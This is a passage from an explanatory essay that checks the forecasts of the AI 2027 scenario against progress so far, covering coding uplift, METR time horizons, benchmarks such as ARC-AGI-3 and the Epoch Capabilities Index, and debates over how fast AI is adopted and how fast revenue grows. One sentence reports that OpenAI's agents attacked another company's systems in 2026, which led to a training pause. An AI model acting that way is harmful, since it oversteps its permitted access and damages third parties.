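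Dividing the scenario's timetable by the pace of progress gives a new date. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding and begins to accelerate research around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or until the end of 2027. The team later used a pace of 75% to estimate that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. It defines this as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

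This method assumes that the rest of the scenario will run at the same fraction of its planned speed as the opening, which was the easy part to predict. The scenario's boldest claim is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates research. Someone who thought that would never happen could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. The fact that events are nearly on schedule so far therefore suggests that the authors judged ordinary progress well, but it is little evidence either way about the acceleration.

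One of the next forecasts to come due looks hard to meet. In a typical run of the original model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's May result was about three hours. The horizon would have to double roughly every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December, and METR couldn't confirm that length with its present tasks.

The team has since looked for measures that don't depend on time horizons. It prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, expects an automated coder to require about 20, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growth from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible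 value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

Methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for a little more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

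The new forecasts also apply only if development goes as fast as is technically possible, and that condition may already not be met. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. If such pauses become common, a late arrival won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

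Other forecasters made the same mistake about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that predictions of benchmark scores were too high overall. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. One forecaster reported in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue, contrary to the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but earns little money.

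In 2026 the errors went the other way. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon for the whole year that already looked too cautious by early March. One year's error is therefore a poor guide to correcting the next year's forecast.

Single benchmarks are unreliable in other ways too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review of widely used tests that found faulty questions, from 2% of the questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another. Companies can also tune their models to a popular test, so scores rise faster than general ability.

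The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The AI Futures Project puts the leading score at 161 in August 2026, rising by about 15 points a year. Chinese models were about seven months behind, or roughly nine points. The index is useful for comparing models and noticing changes in the pace of progress, but it doesn't define a score for human-level AI. At the same rate, the leading score would reach about 226 by the end of 2030, and nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

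ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of general ability, because it puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and another scored 30% in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Whether a forecast that AI would "solve" ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came true could therefore depend on which software the rules allowed.

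That rise was fast enough that a current weakness is poor grounds for ruling out human-level AI. But new weaknesses keep appearing. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game and found that AI struggled to learn from its own experience. Hassabis cites the same weakness to explain why today's systems are not AGI.

### From capable AI to a changed economy

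Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to predict when people will use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work around it. Companies, hospitals and courts will have to make similar changes for AI, and will move slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

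Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using test scores to measure progress in the economy. A model may do very well on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Much of their work is hard to put into a test, which is also why models improve at it more slowly.

The argument about slow adoption mostly doesn't apply to the first stages of *AI 2027*. In those stages, AI has to change only a company that builds it, which has strong reasons to adopt its own product and needs nobody's permission. At Anthropic, AI went from writing almost none of the code to most of it in little more than a year. The adoption lag applies much more strongly to later stages, when AI has to build factories and power stations. Anthropic itself says that greater intelligence can't shorten the decades needed to learn a drug's long-term effects or make elections happen sooner than a constitution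 allows.

In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They disagree mainly about whether anyone is about to build it.

Revenue may be the best running test of adoption, because customers pay for AI they use. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption. That growth rate can't last long. A company that started from OpenAI's $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and grew tenfold annually would take in $20 trillion a year by the end of 2028, about two thirds of what the American economy produces now. The team expects growth to slow soon, and its forecast uses a current rate of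 five to seven times a year.
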